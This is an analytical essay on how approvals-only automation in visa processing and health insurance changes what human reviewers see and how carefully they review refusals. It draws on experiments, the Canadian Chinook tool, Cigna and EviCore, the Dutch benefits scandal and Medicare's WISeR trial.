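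Another division of the tribunal then dealt with his family's applications and said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first division had already decided his case. Someone at the department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. In October 2023 the software treated this record as a sign that he had never made a valid appeal, and cancelled his bridging visa. The Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful.

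Staff then had several chances to correct the mistake. Mr D's lawyer sent them the tribunal's decision, and they replied that Mr D should apply for a new visa. They rejected his first application because they wrongly believed that he had no valid protection claim, and his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. His employer had suspended him, and he and his wife told the department that the family had no income. In one reply, the department told him to stop making new complaints. It granted his third application more than two months after the cancellation.

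It later agreed to review its safeguards and to apologise for the error that led to the visa "ceasing". That word, like DWP's "closure" of a claim, makes it sound as though the visa had simply run out. Mr D had a strong case and a lawyer, and people made both of the later refusals, but neither of them checked whether the computer had been right.

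## How does removing the easy approvals change the officer's task?

Officers would have approved most of the people the software now approves. The software has a larger effect on the files it leaves for officers, which are fewer and harder and include a much higher share from ineligible applicants. An eligible applicant among them, like Rosa, needs officers to judge her as carefully as they did when her file was among thousands of easy ones.

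### A smaller, more doubtful pile

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a visa and 8,000 are eligible. The software approves 6,000, including 60 who are ineligible, and sends the rest to officers.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Eligible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Approved by software | 5,940 | 60 | 99% |
| Sent to officers | 2,060 | 1,940 | 51.5% |

If officers wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible people they see, both before and after the change, wrongful refusals fall from 400 to 103. However, if officers approve 10% of ineligible applicants, as in the earlier calculation, wrongful grants rise from 200 to 254, because officers would have caught 54 of the 60 people whom the software wrongly approved.

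Officers could become much harsher before this advantage disappeared. Wrongful refusals would exceed the old total of 400 only if officers refused more than 19.4% of the 2,060 eligible people sent to them, which is nearly four times the old rate.

However, the gain goes to the 5,940 eligible people whom the software approves. Rosa is one of the other 2,060, who are worse off if the officers' error rate rises at all. If it doubles to 10%, total wrongful refusals still fall from 400 to 206, but wrongful refusals among those 2,060 rise from 103 to 206.

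The 5% figure also makes the system look too good, because it assumes that officers used to make mistakes equally often on easy and hard files. IRCC built Tier 1 from groups that officers had approved about 99% of the time, so they can't have wrongly refused many people in those groups. Suppose instead that officers had been wrongly refusing 1% of the eligible people with easy files and 16.5% of those with hard ones. The old total of wrongful refusals is almost the same, at 399 (59 easy cases and 340 hard ones), but the software now prevents only the 59. The break-even rate is still 19.4%, which is only three percentage points above the officers' old error rate on hard files.

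This second version seems closer to Canada's system. A very strict approval threshold picks out the people officers were least likely to refuse by mistake, so it can't prevent many wrongful refusals.

Removing the easy approvals also makes officers look harsher from outside, even if they judge every file exactly as before. In the second version, they used to refuse 22% of all applicants and now refuse 52% of the people they see. A jump in their refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that they have become harsher, but a department could also wrongly attribute a real change to the new mix of cases.

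Officers might judge the same file more harshly for at least three reasons. They might infer that a referred applicant has failed some test, adapt to a pile in which bad cases are common, or forget what an ordinary approval looks like.

### Treating a referral as a warning

An officer who knows that the software did not approve Rosa has some reason to doubt her eligibility, because about half of referred applicants are eligible, compared with four in five of all applicants. But her file gives him most of the same information. The software referred her because it couldn't find an earlier visit, and he can see that the file shows none. If he counts both the missing visit and the missing approval against her, he uses the same fact twice.

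The closest experiment comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. Each patient was short of breath and might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. The clinicians treated three patients unaided, then six more with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each disease. About half of the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead them.

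Before they began, these clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the disease. They still failed to treat 42% of patients who needed treatment for the diseases on which the model deferred, up from 31% when they worked unaided. The rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed (41%, against 40% unaided). Jabbour and colleagues think the clinicians may have read the deferral as a "no", or concentrated on the diseases for which they could see a score.

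IRCC's instruction not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse is much the same safeguard as the tick-box. The experiment suggests that people can agree to such an instruction and still not follow it. Visa officers may be even more tempted to treat a missing result as evidence. The medical model could have rated a disease either likely or unlikely, so a missing rating favoured neither answer, whereas visa software can only approve, so no result always means that the application didn't get a favourable one.

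Other features of the experiment don't apply to visa officers. Officers don't see scores for other questions that could distract them. All the clinicians did their unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. Officers also handle referred cases every day, whereas most of the clinicians had never used a tool of this kind. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among those who had, compared with 13 among the rest. That comparison is only suggestive, since the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

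Still, if officers' wrongful refusals rose by about a third, as the missed treatments did, the result would depend on officers' original error rate. A 5% rate would become 6.8%, and total wrongful refusals would still be only about 140. A 16.5% rate would become 22%, and the total would be about 460, more than before the government automated any approvals.

Another experiment found that people can be more accurate when they know an AI model has deferred to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 members of the public photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all the photographs because its predictions were too uncertain. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only a message that the model had deferred, against 58.4% when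 they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing them the model's guess made them less accurate, which supports IRCC's decision to withhold its analysis from officers.

But the model there deferred only when its score fell in a middle range and classified all other pictures itself, so a deferral meant that the picture was hard to classify. A referral from approvals-only software means only that the case is not a clear approval, because the software is not allowed to refuse anyone and therefore sends officers the hopeless cases too.

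A government could make its referrals more like the ones in the Serengeti experiment without letting software refuse anyone. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,940 ineligible people in the example had failed a plain test, such as an age limit. If a separate team checked and refused those 1,000, the other officers would receive 3,000 files, 69% of them from eligible applicants. These officers would have less reason to see a referral as a bad sign.

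### Why studies of advice say less

Most research on officials and algorithms concerns explicit advice, such as a risk score, and much of the recent work finds that people resist such advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), 1,345 Dutch civil servants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers gave the lowest score to the teacher with the best written evaluation. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. All of them read that the scores were 95% accurate.

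Of the civil servants, 4.8% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from the algorithm, compared with 8.6% when it came from the consultants. Two earlier experiments with members of the public found no significant difference between the two sources. The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, using an algorithm, wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the two sources was small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants' distrust may therefore have been a reaction to the scandal, and it could fade.

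Newer studies outside the laboratory point the same way:

- In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores to show people reviewing applications to a selective college. Even when the models disagreed sharply about an applicant, the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise her chance of admission.
- Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. They explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too much on past data and didn't know the context.
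- *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, is more favourable to the algorithm. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that it directed their attention to information they could use alongside it.

These results suggest that officials don't automatically obey a machine, but they are weaker evidence about referred cases. A caseworker can dispute a score of 9 out of 10 because it is a definite claim, and she may know something that contradicts it. A visa officer who notices only that eligibility is still open has no claim to test. He may feel a vague doubt about Rosa without thinking of it as advice from a computer. The Dutch experiment also gave participants strong evidence against the score, while a referred visa file may contain little evidence either way.

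An officer who sees only referred files may stop noticing that they are referred, which would weaken the signal. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received algorithmic advice on every case responded to it only weakly, while people who received it at selected moments responded more. An officer who handles some files with eligibility already approved and others with it still open is reminded of the difference when switching between them.

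Green, reviewing earlier research, concludes that people usually depart from an algorithm's advice at the wrong times. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Those professionals at least saw each recommendation. Officers who don't know the triage rules are even less able to notice when the software keeps sending them eligible people from one group.

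The Dutch research also found a kind of selective trust. Among members of the public, 12.3% dismissed a teacher with a low score and a Moroccan-sounding name, compared with 8.6% when the name was typically Dutch. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from people made no clear difference. The civil servants, tested after the scandal, showed the reverse pattern (5.0% for the Moroccan-sounding name and 8.3% for the Dutch one). If a missing approval works like a low score, an officer might give it little weight for most applicants but hold it against those he already doubts.

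### Getting used to bad cases

An officer might become stricter without thinking about the software, because a larger share of the people he sees are ineligible. Suppose that 20% of eligible applicants and 60% of ineligible ones have a large unexplained deposit in their bank account, and that these rates are the same for easy and hard files.

| Applicants with an unexplained deposit | Eligible | Not eligible | Eligible share |
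|---|---|---|---|
| Among all 10,000 applicants | 1,600 | 1,200 | 57% |
| Among the 4,000 sent to officers | 412 | 1,164 | 26% |

An officer who went by the more likely answer would approve people with such a deposit before automation and refuse them afterwards. If he refused them all, he would wrongly refuse 412 eligible people, 20% of those sent to him and slightly more than the break-even rate. He would still make fewer mistakes than if he approved them all, which would mean 1,164 wrongful grants.

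So an officer can become more accurate but worse for eligible applicants. When officers reviewed first-time and returning visitors together, the first-time visitors benefited from the returning visitors' good record. A very careful officer would have noticed that a deposit meant more in a first-time visitor's file, but one who relied on a general impression of applicants would have been lenient to both groups. Removing the returning visitors ends that leniency, and whether it should end depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, the officer should still approve an applicant with a 26% chance of being eligible.

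Psychologists have tested whether people adapt in this way. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to look for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. They analysed results from 25 novices and 21 medical professionals. At first half of the cells were blasts, and later 20% were. These proportions are close to the shares of ineligible people in the worked example, but there the share rises, from 20% to 48.5%.

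When the participants learned after each image whether they had been right, both the professionals and the novices became less willing to call a cell a blast once blasts were rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without this feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly.

One part of the experiment resembles the officers' situation more closely. Twelve people in each group finished a run with feedback in which blasts were rare, then went straight to a run without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. They were still reluctant to report blasts and showed no sign of adjusting by the end of the run. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions, also found that people who had received feedback while disease was rare stayed cautious afterwards. By analogy, officers who learned their job before the easy approvals were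 removed may keep judging applicants much as they did then, at least for a while.

That is good news for Rosa, and officers seem unlikely to get feedback on every case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. But any mistakes visa officers hear about are likely to be wrongful grants, since wrongly refused visitors never travel. Participants in the blast cell experiment learned about both kinds of mistake. Feedback about wrongful grants alone seems likely to push officers towards refusal whatever the mix of cases, though none of these experiments tested this.

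People can also adapt because someone tells them what to expect. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which three groups of radiologists viewed the same chest X-rays after receiving different information about how common disease was. The information had no significant effect on how well they found disease, but it reduced their ability to recognise healthy patients. In a visa office, the equivalent would be more wrongful refusals with no improvement in catching ineligible people. A manager might cause this just by calling the referred pile "the complex tier" or "the risky files".

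New officers could be affected most. They have no habits from before the easy approvals were removed, and during training an instructor may correct each decision they make on referred files. Lyu and colleagues note that people who receive feedback while a target is common tend to report it more readily afterwards. An officer who trains on files where half the applicants are ineligible may therefore start out stricter than more experienced colleagues.

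Comparing a visa officer with someone looking at cells has limits. The participants saw each image for two seconds and finished within about an hour. A cell is either a blast or not, while an officer predicts whether someone will go home, can ask for documents and has to give reasons. The experiments show that skilled people can shift their standards when the mix of cases changes, but not how far officers would shift over several years.

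### Losing sight of ordinary approvals

An officer may also forget how untidy a good application can be. Plenty of returning visitors have a small pension, a daughter abroad or an unexplained deposit, and go home on time. If the software approves them, the officer no longer studies their finances. He then sees these features mostly in files that are doubtful for other reasons, and may come to think of them as signs of a bad application.

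The best-known experiment on shifting categories gives some reason to expect the opposite. As Lyu and colleagues recount it, Levari and others showed people coloured dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish ones blue. In other versions, people judged more neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more borderline research proposals unethical when unethical proposals became rare. If officers react the same way as strong applications become rare, they will count more middling applications as strong and approve them.

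This leniency is less reliable than the caution that feedback produces. Of three studies of people matching photographs of faces, one found a clear shift, one found a small shift and one found none. In the blast cell experiment, the change was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance. People seem most prone to leniency when a category has no fixed boundary and nobody tells them the right answer. Visa eligibility often fits that description, so leniency is a real possibility there.

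However, people judging the dots moved the boundary between two colours; they did not forget what blue looks like. Rosa should worry about a different problem, that officials may lose their knowledge of ordinary cases. No experiment described here followed officials for long enough to test this. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) warns that tools such as eligibility algorithms can erode an institution's knowledge. That seems plausible for an office where staff gradually leave and their replacements have only ever examined referred files.

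IRCC's blind check may help here, although the department designed it for another purpose. If officers rechecked a tenth of the software's approvals in the example, they would receive 600 more files, 594 from eligible people. The eligible share of their files would rise from 51.5% to 58%. More importantly, they would keep reading ordinary applications in full, without knowing which files those were.

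### More time for the hard files

Defenders of automation can reply that officers who don't have to process routine files can spend longer on difficult ones. If every file in the example once took seven minutes and an easy one now takes one, roughly as in IRCC's pilot for China, the 10,000 applications used to take 70,000 minutes. The 6,000 easy files now take 6,000 minutes, which leaves 16 minutes for each of the 4,000 hard ones. An officer could use the extra nine minutes to ask Rosa whether she had ever travelled under another name.

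Some evidence suggests that this division of work suits people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with an AI model's estimate to help them. When the model was confident, people would have done better to follow it. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time. People also spent longer on statements the model was uncertain about. The best design left the uncertain statements to people and automated the rest. Showing people the model's estimate added almost nothing.

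Unlike visa officers, the participants knew what share of the statements were true and learned the right answer each time. The design also automated both confident "true" and confident "false" answers, and treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. So the experiment supports giving people the uncertain cases, but not the ban on automatic refusals. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that with a leading model from 2026, the best mix of people and software would barely beat software alone at this task. If visa software improved as much, the case for a human refusal would have to rest more on hearings and responsibility than on accuracy.

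Officers get the extra time only if managers let them keep it. With the same 70,000 minutes, the office could instead handle about 20,600 applications and keep spending seven minutes on each hard file. Since IRCC adopted the system to cope with rapidly growing numbers of applications, it had good reason to use at least some of the time that way. Shorter queues also help applicants, but they don't make refusals more careful. Automation can also create work. In a survey cited in the Roosevelt Institute report, more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way, though the figure isn't specific to benefit or visa officers.

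Time pressure probably affects the other risks as well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies which found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on automated advice, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less. Approvals-only automation removes the easy files, so the ones left for officers are more complex on average. An officer with seven minutes and a daily target has a strong incentive to refuse a doubtful case because the system did not approve it. Having to explain each refusal to a colleague would give the officer a reason to keep reading the file.

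## Do officers examine the refusals they sign?

Some reviewers sign refusals without examining them. In American health insurance, where a doctor often has to sign a refusal, one company's doctors rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without opening the patients' files. The evidence from Canada is more ambiguous. Visa officers there work fast, explain many refusals in stock phrases and face far more court challenges than they used to, but all of this could have happened without automatic approvals.

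### The spreadsheet that supplies the reasons

Most Canadian immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook, the visa officers' spreadsheet tool, in 2021, through a court case. Abigail Ocran had challenged the refusal of her study permit, arguing that the reasons were contradictory and even inhuman. IRCC responded with an affidavit from one of its directors, which revealed that officers had used Chinook since 2018, including in her case (Mach, 2026, *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*).

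Chinook copies applicants' details out of the department's main case system so that an officer can see many of them on one screen. McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook*, an article from a Canadian law firm, puts the maximum at 1,000 files. Officers can add risk indicators to warn colleagues about a trend, or keywords to flag applications that should be processed quickly, such as one for a trip to a wedding. If they decide to refuse, a notes generator can supply the reasons. According to Meurrens's *Chinook*, officers who open the program see a message saying that the spreadsheet does not replace reading the documents, and that they should write their own note if the generated one doesn't reflect their reasons. The advice is sensible, but writing an accurate note then takes more work than accepting the generated one.

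The department defends Chinook by saying that it contains no artificial intelligence, makes no recommendations and does not make reviews less thorough. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the tool made officers 18–30% more efficient in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020. Less time waiting for slow computers would not have harmed applicants, but the briefing also mentions a shorter review time per application, and it does not measure whether the decisions stayed as good.

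Officers refuse a larger share of the applications they process in Chinook. In 2021 they used it for about 20% of visitor visa decisions and refused 42% of those applicants, compared with an average of 26% for all visitor visas. They used it for 14% of study permit decisions and refused 51%, compared with an average of 40%. Creates and Trecroce (2025), in *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada*, take these figures from a 2022 report by a committee of the House of Commons. The averages include the Chinook cases. For applications processed without it, the refusal rates work out to about 22% for visitor visas and 38% for study permits. However, offices that handled a lot of doubtful applications may have used Chinook more, in which case the rates would differ even if the tool had never changed a decision.

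### Two minutes a file

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer and critic of IRCC, told New Canadian Media that the department's internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. That figure is an average across easy and hard files. In the pilot for China, a low-risk file took 52 seconds. If half of all files took that long and the average were two minutes, the rest would take just over three minutes each, which is still not long to read bank statements, an employer's letter and a lawyer's submission.

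A lawyer who suspects that nobody read a file will find it hard to prove. Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications* reports a case, described by Bellissimo, in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The match is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that nobody read the file, because officers can complete administrative steps in batches. This officer may have read the file an hour earlier and uploaded everything at once. The officer's working notes might have shown whether that happened, but Chinook deletes them when the spreadsheet closes, according to McCarthy Tétrault.

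### Reasons that don't fit the applicant

Refusal letters often cite the applicant's "family ties in Canada and in your country of residence", the purpose of the visit, or personal assets, with no explanation of what was wrong with any of them. Jacqueline Bonisteel, an Ottawa lawyer, told The Canadian Press in May 2026 that five years earlier even a brief refusal gave some sign that an officer had engaged with the evidence. She blames both the technology and the pressure on officers to decide quickly.

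Stock wording is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since an officer who has read every page may still pick the standard phrase. Reasons that contradict the file are much better evidence. An officer refused a client of Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, because the client's family ties in Canada suggested that she would overstay. The client's partner was Canadian, but her children, the rest of her family and her friends were all in the Philippines. Another lawyer, Andrew Koltun, won a court challenge for an Afghan refugee whose evidence an officer had not fully considered. When the case was decided again, the second decision copied the reasons from the first and repeated the mistake.

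Reddy says such errors used to be unusual and are now common. She may be right, but lawyers mostly hear from people with complaints, and nobody has counted these errors in a random sample of refusals. A spokesperson for the immigration minister replied that trained officers make every refusal "following a full human review" and that applicants get a letter explaining the reasons.

IRCC has also started to send applicants the officer's notes with a refusal. Tao told The PIE News, an international education outlet, that the early examples contained the same boilerplate and left out timestamps, triage information and any mention of Chinook. Applicants therefore get the officer's words sooner but learn less about how the officer worked. Creates and Trecroce are a little more hopeful because lawyers have also seen some recent letters with detailed analysis.

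In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University, because her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The refusal letter listed duties that included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Adé, whose doctorate is in the immunology of ageing, had never done or mentioned any of them. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column that draws on the *Toronto Star*'s report of the case, notes that the letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content.

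Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have decided to reject her application. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) insisted that an officer had made the decision and that generative AI was not involved in the final decision, according to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot. IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

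In a briefing note for the minister that same month, IRCC said it did not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". The note also lists summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. Both statements can be true only if a summary doesn't count as support for a decision, but a false summary can still harm an applicant if the officer relies on it.

An officer who had compared the letter with Adé's application would probably not have signed it. Her case therefore shows that an official assurance of human verification can be worthless. But it is only one case, and the error was in text that a machine wrote about her. That is a different problem from an officer treating a missing approval as a warning.

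### Four times as many court cases

People took about 6,400 immigration cases to Canada's Federal Court in 2020, roughly in line with the previous decade. The Canadian Press reports that the number rose to 9,700 in 2021 and to more than 28,000 in 2025. Most of these cases do not concern refugees. In the first quarter of 2026 there were more than 6,600, a slightly slower pace than in 2025.

Lawyers link the surge in court cases partly to automation. IRCC replies that it has decided a record number of applications, and that more people are applying than it has places for. By a rough calculation, growth in applications alone could explain most of the rise. Creates and Trecroce report that IRCC processed 2.6 million applications in 2015 and more than 10 million in 2024, when people filed over 24,000 court cases. If 2015 also had about 6,400 filings, the rate hardly changed, going from 2.5 to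 2.4 cases per 1,000 applications. The two application totals may not cover quite the same kinds of application.

Court filings are a poor measure of bad refusals. Many refused visitors can't afford a lawyer, and by 2024 a case took 14 to 18 months, so someone who wanted to attend a wedding had little reason to sue. Creates and Trecroce say, without giving a number, that government lawyers settle many of the cases people do bring, which suggests those refusals were hard to defend.

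None of the Canadian evidence isolates the effect of triage. IRCC introduced Chinook and the visitor visa model in the same year, and has since faced far more applications and a tighter limit on admissions. Ocran applied for a study permit, and software sorts those applications but doesn't approve any. Refused applicants don't know how the software sorted them, so outsiders can't compare people in Tier 2 with similar people whose files officers handled before 2018. The evidence does suggest that some officers were not reading carefully, which matters whatever the cause, because applicants the software doesn't approve depend on that reading.

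### 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurance gives a closer test of the rule. In many states, software can pay a claim, but the law requires a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement. Its PxDx system checks claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses, and pays those that match the patient's diagnosis. Other claims go to a doctor, but former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

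Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, they would have needed 15,000 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period.

The numbers come from an internal spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that they were counts of refusals. Cigna would not answer detailed questions about them, but it called the suggestion that its doctors rejected claims without examining them "incorrect" and said it had built PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster. It also said that patients had already had the treatment, so the system denied them payment rather than care. It later added, in KFF Health News' *AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*, that the process was simple software without AI. That may all be true, and PxDx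 may also have paid a great many claims automatically, though nobody outside Cigna knows how many. But a doctor should still read a claim before refusing it, even if the system pays other patients automatically.

Cigna wanted the system because it made refusals cheaper. An ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014, when it was paying for every claim for a particular nerve test, it considered adding the test to the list. It estimated that PxDx would reject 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per rejected claim, which would not have covered the cost of an ordinary refusal. The duty to have a doctor review refusals had protected patients mainly because review was expensive, and they lost that protection once a doctor could sign a refusal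 at almost no cost.

Appeals did little to correct mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, or 15,000 of the 300,000.

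ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, later wrote to Cigna about a different group of refusals, about 80% of which had been overturned. If patients won 80% of 15,000 PxDx appeals, Cigna would reverse 12,000 refusals. It could call that a 4% error rate across all 300,000 refusals, even though no one had checked the 285,000 that patients didn't appeal. The true rate would probably lie between 4% and 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

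### More reviews, more refusals

Reviewers at EviCore, a company owned by Cigna, did more than click through the requests they received. Insurers covering about 100 million people hire EviCore to decide in advance whether the insurer will pay for a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. Its algorithm can approve a doctor's request but cannot refuse it. Anything the algorithm does not approve goes to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a refusal. Visa departments use approvals-only automation in almost exactly the same way.

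In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore could increase refusals without changing this rule or telling its doctors to be stricter. The algorithm estimates how likely each request is to be approved. According to five former employees, the company could send every request below 75% for review, or every request below 95% if it wanted more refusals. Some insiders called this control "the dial".

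Suppose 1,000 requests come in. The algorithm scores 600 at 95% or above, 300 between 75% and 95%, and 100 below 75%. The company's doctors would refuse 10% of the middle group and 40% of the lowest.

| Requests sent for review | Number reviewed | Number refused | Share of reviewed requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those scoring below 75% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Those scoring below 95% | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |

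The higher threshold produces 75% more refusals, although no doctor has changed a judgment. The doctors appear more generous because they refuse a smaller share of the requests they see. A visa office could likewise refuse more people by raising its approval threshold and still truthfully say that software had refused nobody.

The extra refusals may have been correct. Insurers cite studies that found 20–45% of some treatments to be wasteful or ineffective, and a more thorough check should find more waste. One former EviCore manager said that human reviewers could notice a grey area that the algorithm missed. But competent reviewers also disagree about grey areas. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder who was short of breath and who died of a cardiac arrest a few months later. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts, of whom three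 thought the examination appropriate and one would not have recommended it. A patient like Cupp has the best chance of approval if no one reviews the request, and otherwise his chances depend on the reviewer.

EviCore's reviewers also worked quickly. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies who joined in 2018, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour and that she often reviewed requests outside her field. That allowed at most four minutes each on average, about twice the time reported for Canadian visa officers. Careful reading would not always have helped, because reviewers had to apply the company's guidelines. A federal audit in 2018 found that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate refusals for 30 patients.

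Cigna, responding for EviCore, said that the company used algorithms only to speed up approvals and that the teams who developed them worked separately from the reviewers. Neither point contradicts the former employees. An algorithm that only approves requests can still control how many the reviewers refuse, because they will refuse more if more reach them, even if they know nothing about the threshold. EviCore also said that the most common reason for a refusal was missing information from the patient's doctor. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and the 75% and 95% thresholds are their illustrations, so the size of the effect is unknown. In Arkansas, which publishes refusal rates, EviCore refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health insurance programme for older people. But EviCore specialises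 in expensive procedures, which insurers would probably refuse more often anyway.

Some insurers had a financial reason to raise the threshold, and under some contracts EviCore kept part of the savings. Visa departments don't profit from refusals in this way, but they may feel pressure to admit fewer people, and raising the threshold would be a discreet way to respond.

### California specifies the review

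California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses the kind of review that Cigna's former doctors described. An algorithm may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional competent in the relevant field must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't escape it by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its software isn't AI.

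The law is stronger than a rule that only requires a human to make the refusal, because it specifies what that person must consider. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds cannot have complied. But the law sets no minimum review time, and it doesn't clearly limit how many requests a company can send to doctors instead of approving automatically. A company that sends more requests to competent doctors, who then read them properly, seems to comply. An opponent could argue that the algorithm "delayed" care by not approving the request, but that would make almost any referral unlawful. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

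### A high score with no explanation

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about what had produced a score. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

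An official in that position knows that something is supposed to be wrong and has to guess what. Childcare claims involved contracts, hours, fees and the parents' own contributions, so someone who kept looking could often find a missing signature or a small discrepancy. The authority treated minor errors harshly, in many cases demanding a whole year's benefit back. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry found that the state had done them unprecedented injustice, which led the government to resign. In December 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

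The model was only part of the cause. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies, and for years the courts accepted the demands for full repayment. Still, the scandal shows how little protection human reviewers may offer if they are given only a reason for suspicion. DWP's staff at least don't know which requests are high-risk. IRCC's officers can often tell that the software did not approve a file, so their position is closer to that of the Dutch reviewers than the British ones, though the signal they get is much weaker.

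### Medicare tries it

In January 2026 the US government began a six-year trial of similar reviews in traditional Medicare, the publicly run version, which had rarely required approval before treatment. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in six states, where private companies use AI to check requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain. A human clinician must review every refusal.

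The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay. CMS, which runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, adjusts their pay for accuracy and speed. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that a company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That penalty is useful only if patients appeal, and Cigna's estimate of a 5% appeal rate suggests many would not.

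The programme's early months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, said the records showed widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, cited 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. The count doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, but letters that the group published in October raise more specific doubts about the reviews. CMS told the company in Washington state that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and saw "denial patterns that raise questions". In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some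 for as long as 23 days, although the company there was supposed to decide within three. That company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

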